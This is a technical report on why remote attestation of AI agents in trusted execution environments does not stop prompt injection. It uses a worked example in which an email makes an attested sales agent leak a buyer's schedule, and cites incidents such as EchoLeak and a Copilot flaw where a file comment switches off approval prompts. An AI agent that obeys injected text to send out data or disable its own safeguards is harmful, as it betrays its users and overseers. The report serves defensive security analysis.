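# Prompt injection and adversarial inputs against faithfully attested AI agents

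## Remote attestation and prompt injection: the basic ideas

An AI agent is a system in which a language model reads inputs, chooses actions and carries them out through tools such as a mailbox, a database or a payment service. Companies have begun to let their agents interact directly with other companies' agents, so each side needs a way to know what it is interacting with. Remote attestation, a procedure by which a machine proves to a distant party what software it runs, partly meets this need.

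In a prompt injection attack, the attacker writes text that an agent will read in the course of its work, and the agent's model follows that text as an instruction when it should have treated it as data. The attack can succeed even when the agent's attestation is sound.

### The parts of an agent and its working loop

The official American description is short. An agent system, in NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), consists of at least one generative AI model plus "scaffolding" software that equips the model with tools. (NIST is the US National Institute of Standards and Technology.) For present purposes it helps to cut a little finer:

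- The model weights are the numbers, often many billions of them, that training has fixed. They determine what text the model produces from a given input.
- The surrounding code is ordinary software that assembles the model's input, interprets its output and runs the tools.
- The system prompt holds the developer's standing instructions, in plain language.
- Tools are functions the model can call, for instance to send an email or query a database.
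- Memory is whatever the agent stores between steps or sessions, such as past conversations and searchable documents.
- The context window is the single sequence of text from which the model computes its next output. Instructions and data sit in it together.

*The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) divides an agent's working cycle into six steps. The agent receives the system prompt and the user's request. It may then fetch background documents, and it may reason in writing about what to do next. The model writes a tool call, which consists of a tool's name and parameters. The surrounding code executes the call. The result goes back into the context window, and the cycle repeats. An agent asked to move a meeting might go through the cycle four or five times, reading a calendar, then an email, then another calendar, before it sends anything.

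On almost every turn, an agent reads text that neither the developer nor the user wrote. Wang and colleagues class the system prompt and the user's request as trusted, tool results as untrusted, and retrieved documents and training data as somewhere in between. This report uses the term "untrusted content" slightly more broadly, for anything the agent reads that an outsider could have written or altered. This content enters the same context window as the developer's instructions. Separator marks divide the pieces, but nothing guarantees that the model will treat them differently.

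This arrangement will seem odd to a security engineer. As *When Agents Handle Secrets* (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, 2026), a survey of protected hardware for agents, explains, compiled code determines what a conventional online service does next, and the data passing through the service does not change that code. In an agent, the model selects which tool to call based on whatever is in its context window.

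### Remote attestation, step by step

Attestation starts with a trusted execution environment (TEE), a hardware-isolated area that protects code and data from the machine's operator and can sign statements about what it runs. Much of the protection comes from encryption. A dedicated engine encrypts data on its way into memory and decrypts it only for computation, according to RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation*, so the data stays protected if an attacker controls the operating system. Intel and AMD sell TEEs large enough to hold a whole virtual machine. Nvidia's H100 extends the protected area to the graphics processor, which matters for language models because their weights and intermediate results are held there most of the time.

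Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, built attestation into a working agent on Amazon's cloud and give a clear account of the procedure. With one common addition, the random number in the second step, it runs as follows:

1. As the TEE loads a program, it computes a cryptographic hash of it, a short string that comes out different if anyone changes even one character of the program. This hash is the measurement. It can cover code, weights or configuration, depending on what the builder chose to include.
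2. The party that wants proof sends a fresh, unpredictable number, called a nonce.
3. The hardware puts the measurement and the nonce into a document and signs it with a key that neither the program nor the machine's operator can extract.
4. The recipient checks the signature, following a chain of certificates back to the chip maker or cloud provider, and confirms that the nonce is the one it sent.
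5. The recipient compares the measurement with an expected value, which it may have computed itself from published source code.

Jin and colleagues also use the signed document to tie a particular answer to the program that gave it. Write *f* for the program, *x* for the user's input, *s* for any secret input and *r* for the output, so that *r* = *f*(*x*, *s*). The document then carries two hashes, the measurement *m* of *f* and a commitment *d* = Hash(*x*, *r*). A user who holds *x* and *r* can recompute *d*, and a user who has the source of *f* can recompute *m*. The secret *s* stays secret. (In their system it is the developer's private agent, which runs under a public safety filter.)

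The researchers then altered a line of the code they had promised to run, and the measurement failed to match in all 10 attempts. They also changed a random byte of the signed document and, in a separate test, changed the agent's answer. The checks caught all 100 attempts of each kind. Producing a document took about a tenth of a second, and checking one took about 5 milliseconds. These were simple forms of tampering and the result was expected from the cryptography, but it shows that the procedure works on a real agent with a tolerable delay.

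Without the nonce, a machine could run the approved program once, save the signed document, switch to another program and keep presenting the old document. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (RFC 9334), by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, is the standard treatment. It explains that the nonce shows only that the hardware signed the document after the nonce existed. The values inside the document may be much older, and measurements taken when the program was loaded usually are.

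An attacker can also relay somebody else's genuine attestation evidence. Mihalcea (2026), in *Security Goals and Use Cases for Integrating Remote Attestation*, therefore asks protocol designers to bind the evidence cryptographically to the specific connection between the two parties. Otherwise a buyer could check one machine and send data to another.

RFC 9334 also supplies the names of the roles:

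- The attester is the machine that produces evidence about itself.
- The verifier appraises that evidence, typically by comparing it with known-good "reference values", and issues a result.
- The relying party uses the result to decide something, such as whether to share data or act on a request.

In what Birkholz and colleagues call the background-check model, the relying party receives the evidence and forwards it to a verifier, much as an employer asks a former employer about a candidate. In the passport model, the attester sends the evidence to the verifier first and then presents the result to any relying party it chooses. One machine can be both verifier and relying party. Birkholz and colleagues also draw a useful distinction between trustworthiness, which is a quality of the other system, and trust, which is a choice somebody makes about that system. Attestation provides information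 about trustworthiness, but the relying party still decides whether to trust the system.

The fifth step, the comparison, is of little use to a relying party that doesn't know which code the matching hash stands for. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) points out this limit for agents with proprietary code. Such an agent can prove that a specific program ran, but the relying party still can't tell whether the program is any good. One solution is for an auditor to inspect the code privately and publish a verdict tied to its hash. The rest of this discussion assumes that the relying party knows exactly which code the expected measurement refers to and approves of it.

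### Direct and indirect prompt injection

Willison (2022) proposed the name "prompt injection" in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* in September 2022. The day before, Riley Goodside had posted examples of a model following instructions contained in text it was asked to translate. The name echoes SQL injection, an older attack in which a database executes part of a user's input as a command.

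In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, defines prompt injection as a mistake developers make when they combine their own instructions with untrusted content in a single prompt and then rely on the output as though a firm boundary separated the two. Current language models do not enforce such a boundary.

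In direct prompt injection, the attacker types the injected text into the system, as any user would. This can be a nuisance or worse for whoever runs the system, but the attacker has to use the system directly. Indirect prompt injection doesn't require this, because the attacker leaves the text somewhere the agent will fetch it while handling an innocent user's request. David C gives the example of a recruiter who has a model score job applications, one of which contains hidden text telling the model to approve it.

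Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, were the first to study indirect prompt injection, and they demonstrated it against Microsoft's Bing Chat, among other systems. Of the several delivery routes they identified, two matter most here. An attacker can plant text on a web page or in a code repository and wait for a system to retrieve it, or can email the text to a chosen target whose automated assistant will process it. They also foresaw that email becomes dangerous when an assistant reads messages from strangers, has access to private data and can send messages of its own.

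That combination has since caused a problem in a real product, Microsoft Copilot. Forough and colleagues cite EchoLeak, a 2025 exploit in which a single malicious email could make Copilot send out sensitive data without the user doing anything. Research has also shifted toward indirect injection. Of the 37 attack papers that Wang and colleagues collected up to October 2025, 20 concern indirect injection and 17 direct, and most of the work on agents specifically is now about indirect injection.

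An adversarial input is any input chosen to make a model misbehave. The term covers more than prompt injection, since automated search can find strings that look like gibberish but still steer a model. A hijacked agent is one whose actions serve an attacker even though its code, weights and credentials are unchanged.

### A buyer, a seller and an email

Suppose a manufacturer's purchasing agent (the buyer's agent) wants to order components from a supplier's sales agent (the seller's agent). The buyer's agent has a delivery schedule listing which parts must reach which factory on which dates. The seller's agent needs the schedule to quote a price, but the schedule is confidential because a competitor could infer the manufacturer's production plans from it.

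The buyer's agent is the relying party and also acts as its own verifier. The seller's agent is the counterpart, the agent whose trustworthiness is in question, and the machine it runs on is the attester. Before sending anything, the buyer's agent issues a nonce and receives signed evidence in return. It confirms that the signature leads back to the chip maker, that the nonce is correct, that the evidence belongs to this connection, and that the measurement equals the hash of a version of the sales agent that the buyer's engineers have reviewed and approved. It then sends the schedule. This is a textbook use of remote attestation, and Birkholz and colleagues list the release of confidential data to an attested system among their reference cases.

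The seller's agent also answers the sales inbox, which anyone can write to. That afternoon, a stranger sends an email containing text written for the model. The agent reads the email into its context window, the model treats part of it as an instruction, and the agent sends the buyer's schedule to the stranger with the same email tool it uses for quotations.

If the buyer's agent now asked for a second attestation, it would pass because the code and weights are still the approved ones. An email still determines what happens to the schedule, even though no one has stolen a key or broken into the machine and nobody at the seller has acted in bad faith.

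*Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (Nguyen and Husain, 2026) gives rough estimates of this from an experiment. The researchers simulated organisations whose agents make requests of one another, and switched on defences one layer at a time. One layer compares an agent's model, tools and system prompt with approved versions before the agent acts. They planned 75 trials of each attack, across five models and five wordings. Five judge models, four of which were also being tested, voted on whether each attempt had been stopped.

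| Attack | Stopped without the configuration check | Stopped with it |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody swaps the model | 0% | 100% |
| Somebody edits the system prompt | 27% | 100% |
| Prompt injection | 52% | 52% |

The 52% is not a reliable estimate, because the models were small or old ones such as GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.1-8B, and the share of attacks stopped ranged from zero on two models to 93% on another. The configuration check was also a plain comparison inside the simulation, with no TEE and no signed evidence. But the check's lack of effect in the last row does carry over to real attestation. A prompt injection changes none of the values that the check compares, so better hardware behind the same comparison would not change the result. The attacks that did fail in that row failed because a model happened not to follow the injected instructions.

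Attested agents can also fail in other ways that are easily confused with this one. The hardware may be broken, so that an operator can read or alter what the TEE is supposed to protect. The attestation may also be forged. Birkholz and colleagues warn that an attacker who compromises the signing keys, or the factory process that installs them, can fabricate evidence. In both cases the proof itself is unreliable, and the remedy is better chips and better key handling. These failures are not covered here.

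Secretly poisoned weights are also a separate problem, though a more closely related one. Forough and colleagues observe that a model corrupted during training will attest correctly and then faithfully produce corrupted output. In that case the fault was already in what the buyer approved, and a good enough inspection of the weights or their history might have found it. The weights of the seller's agent in the example have not been tampered with. According to Forough and colleagues, work on TEEs conventionally makes four assumptions: the hardware behaves as specified, the measured code is the code the relying party means to trust, the cryptography holds, and the verifier does its checks properly. All four hold for the buyer and the seller, yet the stranger still obtained the schedule.

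## What an attestation measures, at launch and during operation

The buyer's agent confirmed that the seller's code and weights were the approved ones. An attestation can also cover other things, and it can be repeated. Measuring more things, or measuring them more often, helps against some attacks, but neither would have stopped the email that led to the stolen schedule.

### What the evidence can cover

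*Entity Attestation Token (EAT) Profile for Autonomous AI Agents* (Messous, Morand and Liu, 2026) proposes a list of what an agent should be able to prove about itself. It is a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards. The draft extends the Entity Attestation Token, an existing IETF format in which evidence consists of "claims", which are labelled fields in a signed message.

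| Part of the agent | Field in the draft | Content of the field |
|---|---|---|
| Code image | No field of its own; the TEE's launch measurement covers it | Hash |
| Supporting software | Bill of materials | Link, hash or short list of components |
| Model | Model hash, and a separate hash of the model's computational graph | Hashes |
| System prompt | None so far | None |
| Input policy | Digest of the policy document | Hash |
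| Interfaces | Addresses that the agent may call | Text |
| Capabilities | Names of high-level functions | Text |
| Data retention | A period such as "session" or "24h" | Text |
| Training data | Identifier of the dataset | Text |

The proposal is still a useful inventory, but it currently has no official standing. The February 2026 version was an individual submission that no working group had adopted. IETF drafts lapse after six months unless renewed, and this one expired on 27 August 2026.

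A verifier can compare a hash with an approved value. The text fields are weaker evidence because they are only declarations. A signature on the list of permitted addresses shows who issued the list and that nobody has altered it since, but the agent's code still has to refuse every other address. The code also has to enforce the data retention policy, so the buyer is relying on somebody's review of that code, and the field only gives the reviewer a promise to check.

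Messous and colleagues use "input policy" to mean limits on the setting in which an agent may operate, such as a geographical region, rather than a filter against hostile text. They also recommend hashing the model file rather than the numbers in memory after loading, so the model hash identifies what the agent loaded.

They mention prompts only as something that attestation could cover in future, but attesting prompts is already technically possible. Nguyen and Husain built a system in which an agent's own organisation writes the hash of the approved system prompt into the agent's identity token, along with its approved model and tools. Each request then carries a signed report of what the agent is running, and the receiving organisation compares the report with the token. The report comes from the machine that hosts the agent, so a compromised host could falsify it, but a TEE would prevent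 this.

An earlier IETF draft, *Capability Attestation Extensions for the Entity Attestation Token (EAT)*, which has also expired, addressed agents' functional, reasoning and operational capabilities. Messous and colleagues describe their own claims as measurable, in contrast to that draft's, although their profile also has a free-text capabilities field. A relying party would most like a field for how the agent responds to hostile text. The profile has none, and it is hard to see what anyone would hash to fill it.

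### What the agent reads after launch

All of these fields describe the agent before it has read anything. In the course of an afternoon the seller's agent might then take in:

- messages from customers, colleagues, strangers and other companies' agents
- web pages and documents that it retrieves
- results from its tools, such as rows from a stock database or an error message
- its own memory, including notes that it wrote in earlier sessions
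- answers from models that run on somebody else's machines

Memory is a difficult case because it looks like part of the agent but changes as the agent runs. It may have been empty when the buyer's engineers approved the system and now hold six months of correspondence, some of it from people unknown to the seller. Forough and colleagues list this accumulation of state among the ways agents differ from conventional online services, which mostly keep little state or move through well-defined stages.

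Many agents use a remotely hosted model. They send their context window to a model provider and receive text back, so there is no model file inside the seller's TEE to hash. For this case, Messous and colleagues suggest that the evidence include a model identifier, which the verifier can match against a statement from the provider. The buyer then relies on the provider's word that the named model is the one running. Unless the provider also attests its own servers, the model's answers are outside input to the measured code, like emails and web pages.

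### From a matching hash to an expected action

Write *c* for the agent's code, *w* for its weights, *k* for its configuration (the system prompt, the tool list and the settings) and *h* for its history, meaning everything that has entered the agent since launch, in order. The next action *a* is then

*a* = *F*(*c*, *w*, *k*, *h*)

Models usually pick each word partly at random, and the random draws can count as part of *h*. A matching attestation fixes *c*, *w* and *k* but has to leave *h* open, since an agent that read nothing new would be useless.

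Now split *h* into *u*, which comes from people entitled to instruct the agent, and *z*, which an outsider could have written. Let *G*(*u*) be the set of actions that are acceptable given *u*. What the buyer needs is

*F*(*c*, *w*, *k*, *u*, *z*) ∈ *G*(*u*), for every *u* and every *z*

Testing can establish this only for the values of *z* that somebody tried. A context window of 100,000 tokens (word fragments), with a vocabulary of 100,000, has 10^500,000 possible contents, so the tested share is always negligible. Programmers can prove things about all possible inputs to ordinary programs by reasoning from the code, even when there are too many to test, but there is no established way to do the same from billions of weights. The attacker also searches for a *z* that works, so a low failure rate on typical inputs is only mildly reassuring.

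The set *G*(*u*) also needs a definition, because useful agents have to act on what outsiders write. For example, an agent that pays invoices should pay the amount on the invoice. *Relativising Integrity and Robustness* (Dongol, 2026) offers a definition that doesn't require a separate policy for each task. It compares the real agent with a reference agent that has the same plan and permissions, but whose model treats untrusted content as data and never follows instructions in it. The real agent has "relative integrity" if anything an attacker can make it do is something the reference agent could also do, given the same trusted inputs and some choice of untrusted content. If the user asks the agent to pay one invoice, an invoice that induces a second payment violates this property, because the reference agent would pay once whatever the invoice contained.

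However, an invoice that names the attacker as payee does not violate it, because the reference agent would pay that invoice too. Dongol blames this weakness on the plan. That seems right, but it means that even a complete proof about the model would leave the buyer with questions about what the owner asked the agent to do.

The route from "the hash matches" to "the seller's agent will act as expected" therefore runs through at least seven premises:

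1. The evidence is genuine, recent and tied to this connection. The signature, the nonce and the binding support this.
2. The code, weights and configuration that the hardware measured are the ones the buyer approved. The hash supports this, and very strongly.
3. The measurement took in everything that shapes the agent at launch. The hash does not support this. If the seller left the system prompt out, the hash will match whatever the prompt contains.
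4. The measured parts are still the same now. The hash supports this in part. The TEE stops the machine's operator from altering them, but the agent's own code may be able to.
5. The approved code contains no exploitable mistakes. The hash does not support this.
6. The approved model does its ordinary work properly. The hash does not show this, but it makes other evidence usable. If somebody has tested these exact weights with this exact prompt, the buyer knows that the results apply to the system it is talking to.
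7. The agent acts acceptably whatever an outsider writes to it. The hash does not support this, and neither do ordinary tests.

Reviewers can miss flaws in the code around the model, which builds prompts, interprets the model's output and runs the tools. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (2026), a source-code audit of this kind of software, reports that research on prompt injection mostly assumes the code works correctly. It describes, for example, code that writes untrusted headers into logs that a model later reads. If reviewers miss a flaw like this, every copy with the approved hash contains it, including the one attested to the buyer.

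Better review can reduce the number of such mistakes. The stranger's email is a problem for the last premise because it exploited no mistake in the code.

### The case for attestation as a trust anchor

The Confidential Computing Consortium, a Linux Foundation project whose members include hardware vendors and cloud providers, strongly supports attestation. Martinez, in *Agentic AI Security is moving fast. Here’s where to start*, calls it the "architectural trust anchor" for autonomous systems. Martinez argues that an agent handles sensitive data continuously with no human watching, and that in an ordinary cloud the host's software and staff can read or alter everything it does. Attestation lets a remote party rule out such access before any data goes in, and repeat the check later.

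The Confidential Computing Consortium's *CCC response to NIST-2025-0035* applies this to agents that deal with each other. It recommends binding an agent's identity to a measurement of the code it runs and to a policy on what it may do. Key servers would release passwords and decryption keys only to agents that had passed attestation. This would improve on static API keys (long-lived passwords for programs), which work for anyone who copies them.

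Forough and colleagues reach a more guarded view by asking which attacker each guarantee works against. Their table has four adversaries, from the weakest to the strongest, and it condenses to this:

| Adversary | Where protected hardware helps | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| An outsider who can only supply content | Data that stays inside the TEE remains confidential | Malicious content, and unsafe plans that the agent faithfully carries out |
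| Another customer on the same machine | Isolation is stronger than in ordinary virtual machines | Leaks through timing and shared hardware |
| The infrastructure operator | Inputs, model and memory stay confidential; the measured code runs as written | Truthfulness of outside services, outages, and data that has left the TEE |
| A compromised agent in the same workflow | Agents can prove their identity and authenticate their messages | Honesty of an authenticated agent, and trust passed along a chain of agents |

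Attestation protects best against the infrastructure operator, the adversary that TEEs were designed to defeat. The stranger who emailed the seller's agent belongs in the top row. That attacker has no privileges on any machine and is the weakest of the four, yet attestation protects least against this kind of attack. The buyer's check protected it from the cloud company that hosts the seller's agent, and from anyone at the seller who might have swapped the program.

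So far the two positions are compatible. Martinez asks how a company can know that the environment its AI runs in hasn't been compromised, and attestation is a good way to check this. The positions differ on tools, however. Many agents reach their tools through servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a common interface. The Confidential Computing Consortium argues that running these servers in attested TEEs prevents tool poisoning. This is true if poisoning means tampering with the tool's software. But Forough and colleagues point out that an attested tool can still return harmful instructions, because a search tool whose software is intact will return a malicious web page.

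A similar gap affects the Consortium's account of "confused deputy" attacks, in which one party tricks another into misusing authority that the first party lacks. The Consortium attributes these attacks between agents to their inability to verify each other's code before sharing a secret. Verification stops a deceiver that runs unapproved code. But the seller's agent ran approved code and passed verification, and the stranger who deceived it was a person using email, who had no code to verify. Forough and colleagues make the stronger argument on this point.

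### Measuring again during operation

The obvious remedy for a stale launch measurement is to measure again. Engineers who work on small embedded devices have studied this for years. They call the underlying difficulty the time-of-check to time-of-use problem. A check shows a device's state at one moment, and the device may change before anyone relies on the result.

*On the TOCTOU Problem in Remote Attestation* (De Oliveira Nunes, Jakkamsetti and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of electricity sensors in a city. An attacker reprograms the sensors to report false readings and restores the original program just before the daily check. Malware can also erase itself when it detects an incoming attestation request. Checking more often shortens the time in which tampering can go undetected, but on a small device the constant hashing can leave too little computing time for the device's real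 work.

In RATA, De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues add a small piece of hardware that records when the program memory last changed. The record is kept in a protected region that the attestation covers, so the verifier learns what the program is and how long it has been unchanged. If malware is installed and removed between two checks, the recorded time shows that the memory changed. They prove the scheme secure and formally verify the implementation.

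RATA is designed for chips with a few dozen kilobytes of memory. If the seller's server had the same feature, the buyer would learn after the theft that the agent's program had not changed since that morning's launch. The report would be accurate, but the schedule would still have been stolen. RATA solves the time-of-check problem for program memory, but a prompt injection doesn't need to change program memory.

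The IETF is now working on later measurement for ordinary internet connections. In the July 2026 draft for its SEAT working group, Mihalcea observes that evidence from the start of a connection can't show that the other side stays trustworthy throughout. Ideally the relying party could confirm that every later configuration change follows a policy it accepts, but the draft's contributors know of no current system that provides this. Frequent re-attestation shortens the exposure but can't eliminate it, because a malicious change can always happen between two measurements.

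The draft also describes attestation triggered by an operation, with AI agents as an example. Before an agent makes a payment, changes a configuration or runs a privileged command, it would have to present fresh evidence tied to the existing connection. The evidence should reflect whatever currently affects the agent's behaviour, such as its enabled capabilities, policy settings and permissions. This is more useful to a relying party than a fixed timetable because the check happens just before the risky action. Mihalcea's draft sets this as a requirement for later designs but does not yet specify a protocol. The draft will lapse on 21 January 2027 unless the group renews it.

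The Confidential Computing Consortium acknowledges that the platform can't measure a confidential workload while it runs, because the isolation that keeps out the operator also keeps out the operator's monitoring tools. Evidence about the agent's current state therefore has to come from software inside the TEE. The relying party trusts that software because of the launch measurement.

The use case in Mihalcea's draft draws on *Dynamic Attestation for AI Agent Communication* (Jiang and Wang, 2025), a draft that expired in May 2026. Jiang and Wang want evidence to cover the platform, a manifest of the agent's models, tools and policies, and the agent's "committed runtime context". Of these, evidence of the runtime context comes closest to measuring *h*.

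Suppose the seller's agent hashed its whole context window and signed the result. Attestation works by comparison with a known-good value, and the context window wouldn't have one because nobody approved that afternoon's emails in advance. To interpret the hash, the buyer would need the text behind it, which includes other customers' correspondence, and would then have to judge whether any of that text might mislead the model. After an incident, the hash could help prove what the agent had read, but it wouldn't help the buyer decide whether to send the schedule.

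### An injection that changed the settings

Repeated measurement does catch some injections. CVE-2025-53773 is a flaw in GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant that can edit files and run commands on a programmer's computer and normally asks for approval before doing something risky. Dongol describes an attack in which a comment in a source file could make Copilot switch off its approval prompts and then run a command. *GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2025), the entry for this flaw in the CVE Program's public catalogue, lists Microsoft's Visual Studio 2022 as affected from version 17.14.0 until the fix in 17.14.12. The entry gives a severity of 7.8 out of 10, and the assessment attached in August 2025 recorded no known exploitation.

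In the notation above, the injected text arrived in *z* and changed *k*. Nobody was attesting Copilot on programmers' computers, but if someone had been, a measurement at launch would have matched because the settings had not yet changed. A second measurement, taken after the settings changed and before the command ran, would not have matched if it covered the settings. A check triggered by the command itself, as Mihalcea's draft envisages, would have happened in that interval.

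A periodic check would probably have come too late, because an agent can take both steps within seconds. Detecting a mismatch an hour later would alert the owner but wouldn't undo the harm. A simpler remedy for this class of attack is to store the settings where the agent's tools can't write. The launch measurement of the code is then sufficient, because the approved code has no way to change *k*.

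EchoLeak, an exploit of Microsoft Copilot, needed only one malicious email. According to Dongol, the email got Copilot to put the user's data in the web address of an image in its answer, and the user's software then fetched the image. The injection steered one output and changed no settings, so *c*, *w* and *k* were the same before, during and after the attack. Every measurement would have matched, however often anyone measured. The stolen schedule is a similar case.

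Settings suit re-measurement because they seldom change and somebody can approve their values beforehand. An injection can plant a false note in an agent's long-term memory and influence its actions for weeks. Re-measuring the memory would show a changed hash, but normal use also changes the memory every day, so the verifier couldn't tell from the hash whether an injection had occurred.

### The path through the program

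The stranger's email worked without changing the seller's agent's software because it reached the model as text in the same context window as the system prompt and the buyer's request. The model multiplies the numbers that represent this text by its weights, layer after layer, to produce one token, then repeats the process for the next. The program and weights are the same whether the text is an honest enquiry or an attack, and only the numbers being processed differ. The surrounding code then runs whatever tool call the model produces. Sending the buyer a quotation and carrying out the theft both use the email tool, but with different addresses.

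Researchers studying embedded devices faced a version of this problem long before language models could use tools. Some attacks exploit a memory error to make a program run pieces of its own code in an order the programmer never intended, without changing the code. Ordinary attestation misses these attacks because the code still matches the approved version. Researchers responded with control-flow attestation, in which the device reports the path its program took as well as the program's hash.

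In *ReCFA*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2021) built a version for large commercial programs. They first analyse the program to find which jumps between its parts are legitimate, and add code that records calls, returns and other jumps as the program runs. The raw record would be enormous, so the device folds repeated loops together and compresses the rest before sending it. The verifier reconstructs the sequence and checks each jump against the legitimate ones. It also keeps its own list of where each function call should return, so it can detect a return to the wrong place.

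Control-flow attestation would detect an attacker taking over the seller's software through a memory error. It would not detect the email, because reading the inbox, running the model and calling the email tool is a legitimate path that the seller's agent follows dozens of times a day.

The closest parallel in the embedded-systems literature is a data-only attack, which corrupts a value that the program uses to make decisions while the program continues along permitted paths. Zhang and colleagues exclude these attacks from what their system is meant to detect. Cloosters, Rodler and Davi (2020) point out in *TeeRex* that such attacks would remain possible even if a defence enforced the permitted paths perfectly. Some control-flow schemes catch data-only attacks that push a program onto a path it has never taken. This helps little with an agent, because its paths are few and general, and the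 same few steps can send any text to any address.

Prompt injection is worse in one respect than the older data-only attack. A data-only attack needs a memory error, which programmers can find and fix. The email attack needed no such error, because the seller's code is meant to read emails into the context window.

One response is to compare the agent's actions with limits declared in advance instead of measuring its software. *Attestation is All You Need* (Li, Niu and colleagues, 2026) takes this approach and calls it "behavioral attestation", but it is monitoring. It tells a relying party how the agent behaves, whereas remote attestation covers the agent's code.

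### A precedent: correctly measured code and a bad input

Soundly attested software was vulnerable to malicious input well before AI agents existed. Intel's SGX, an early TEE, protects one part of a program, called the enclave. The rest of the program, the host, is untrusted, but it calls the enclave's functions and supplies their inputs. Cloosters and colleagues built a tool that searches enclave code for inputs a malicious host could exploit. They found vulnerabilities in every enclave they analysed except the contact-discovery service of the messaging app Signal, which had a comparatively small and simple interface. The vulnerable enclaves included fingerprint-reader software on Lenovo and HP laptops and a sample written by Intel engineers.

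One of their cases closely resembles the problem with agents. A sample enclave in the Rust SGX SDK, a toolkit for writing enclaves in a language designed to prevent memory errors, opened encrypted internet connections. When it created a session, it gave the host the session's memory address, which the host sent back with each later request. The enclave checked that the returned address wasn't empty and that the session didn't lie entirely outside the enclave's protected memory. The second check wrongly accepted an object that lay partly inside and partly outside, so a malicious host could pass off a forged session as a real one. Dongol notes that the host could then choose the key with which the enclave encrypted the user's data.

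An attestation of this enclave would have been accurate throughout, even when the code accepted an input from somebody it had no reason to trust. The hardware worked, the measured code was the published code, and a relying party who had read the source would have seen two checks that looked sensible.

The developers fixed the flaw by no longer passing addresses. The enclave now keeps its own table of sessions and gives the host an identifier for each. When the host hands an identifier back, the enclave accepts it as a session only if it is in the table. *SGXFuzz Efficiently Synthesizing Nested Structures for SGX Enclave Fuzzing* (2022), a later study of the same kind of flaw, gives the general rule that this fix follows: code inside the enclave must sanitise everything a potential attacker can send it.

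The new design made attestation more useful to a relying party. The approved hash now identified code that handled every possible session identifier correctly, and a reviewer could confirm this by reading a few lines. The reviewer could in effect establish the "for every *z*" claim for that one input, because the enclave could list all the valid values. The seller's agent can't list the valid emails, because a legitimate email may contain almost any sentence, including requests the agent should carry out, such as a customer asking it to send the quotation to a colleague at a different address.

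## How untrusted text redirects an agent that runs as attested

The seller's code has no list of valid emails to check the stranger's message against, so it passes the message to the model, which has to work out which sentences to act on. The email becomes a tool call in a few steps, and no code checks at any step whether the stranger is entitled to give the agent orders.

### From the inbox to a tool call

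The mail tool returns the email as text. The surrounding code puts this text into the context window under a label for tool results, after the system prompt and the earlier conversation. A tokeniser splits the whole sequence into tokens, and the model looks up a vector (a list of several thousand numbers) for each token in a single table. The word "send" therefore starts out with the same vector whether the seller's engineers or the stranger wrote it.

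In each layer, the model updates the vector at every position by mixing in information from earlier positions, a step known as attention. The last position matters most, because the model computes the next token from it. Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, split what attention mixes in at such a position into two sums:

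information mixed in = Σ *α*ⱼ*v*ⱼ (over trusted tokens) + Σ *α*ⱼ*v*ⱼ (over untrusted tokens)

Here *v*ⱼ carries the information from token *j*, and *α*ⱼ is the weight the model gives it. The model computes these weights from the text itself, so the wording of the email affects how much the email counts. A designer can't set the second sum to zero without leaving the agent unable to read its mail.

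After the last layer, the model has a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, adds it to the sequence and repeats. Some of the resulting text is prose, and some is a tool call in an agreed format. The surrounding code checks that the format is valid and that the tool exists, then runs the tool. The model's text therefore replaces the condition a programmer would have written to decide whether to send a file.

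If the buyer's schedule is not already in the context window, the theft takes two rounds, with one tool call to fetch the schedule from the agent's records and another to email it.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), by researchers at Google, the University of California San Diego and other institutions, recommends treating the model as an untrusted component. Something outside the model should approve each request at the "action boundary", the interfaces through which the agent reads files, runs commands or uses the network. Attestation can obscure the need for this because the seller's model runs inside the TEE and its weights are part of the measurement, so it looks like trusted software even though strangers can influence its output.

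In *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026) rebuilt 96 reported agent incidents as 108 offline simulations and paired nearly all of them with a control that lacked only the suspected cause. For injections, they replaced the attacker's text with neutral text of the same length in the same place. The model, system prompt and tools did not change, so a measurement of the agent would have been the same in both conditions. In the 43 simulations where the cause was an untrusted instruction, five models did the reported harm in 0% to 28% of runs with the attacker's text and in at most 1% of control runs.

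The 0% was for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the 28% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, so the choice of model matters a good deal. But the test used the same attack texts, taken from published incidents, on every model, and an attacker who tailored the text to one model would probably do better.

### Labels and separators

Developers label the source of each piece of text, with separate labels before the system prompt, the user's request and each tool result. Some also put tags around retrieved text and tell the model to treat everything between the tags as data. All of these markers are tokens in the same sequence as the text they mark, and their embeddings come from the same table. They work only to the extent that the model has learned in training to respond differently to text after different markers.

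One weakness of separators is that an attacker can forge them. Pant and colleagues point out that a separator typed into a message gets the same vector as a genuine one. Ordinary code can prevent this for reserved markers by never converting outside text into them.

A genuine label can also fail, because the model may do what the email asks despite having correct information about where it came from. According to *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, persistent attackers have consistently got past explicit delimiters. A token's position in the sequence is also a clue to its source, since the system prompt normally comes first, but the model has to learn how to use that clue too.

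Databases can prevent the same problem with a "prepared statement". The database interprets the command before it receives the user's value, so the value can't become part of the command, whatever it contains. A reviewer can confirm this by reading the database's code. Language models have no equivalent code. Training them to rank sources makes the labels more effective, but the ranking is learned, and nothing enforces it.

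### The inseparability argument

In June 2026, Pant and colleagues argued that better training can't fully prevent prompt injection. They set out to prove that perfect prevention is mathematically impossible in any model that processes instructions and data through the same representations.

They first define what perfect prevention means. Write *t* for the trusted text and *z* for the outsider's text. Let *D*(*t*, *z*) be the probabilities that the model gives to each "control" decision, such as refusing a request, authorising a tool call or writing to memory. The model has the property they call Semantic-Faithful Control if

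*D*(*t*, *z*) = *D*(*t*, *z*′) whenever *z* and *z*′ have the same meaning

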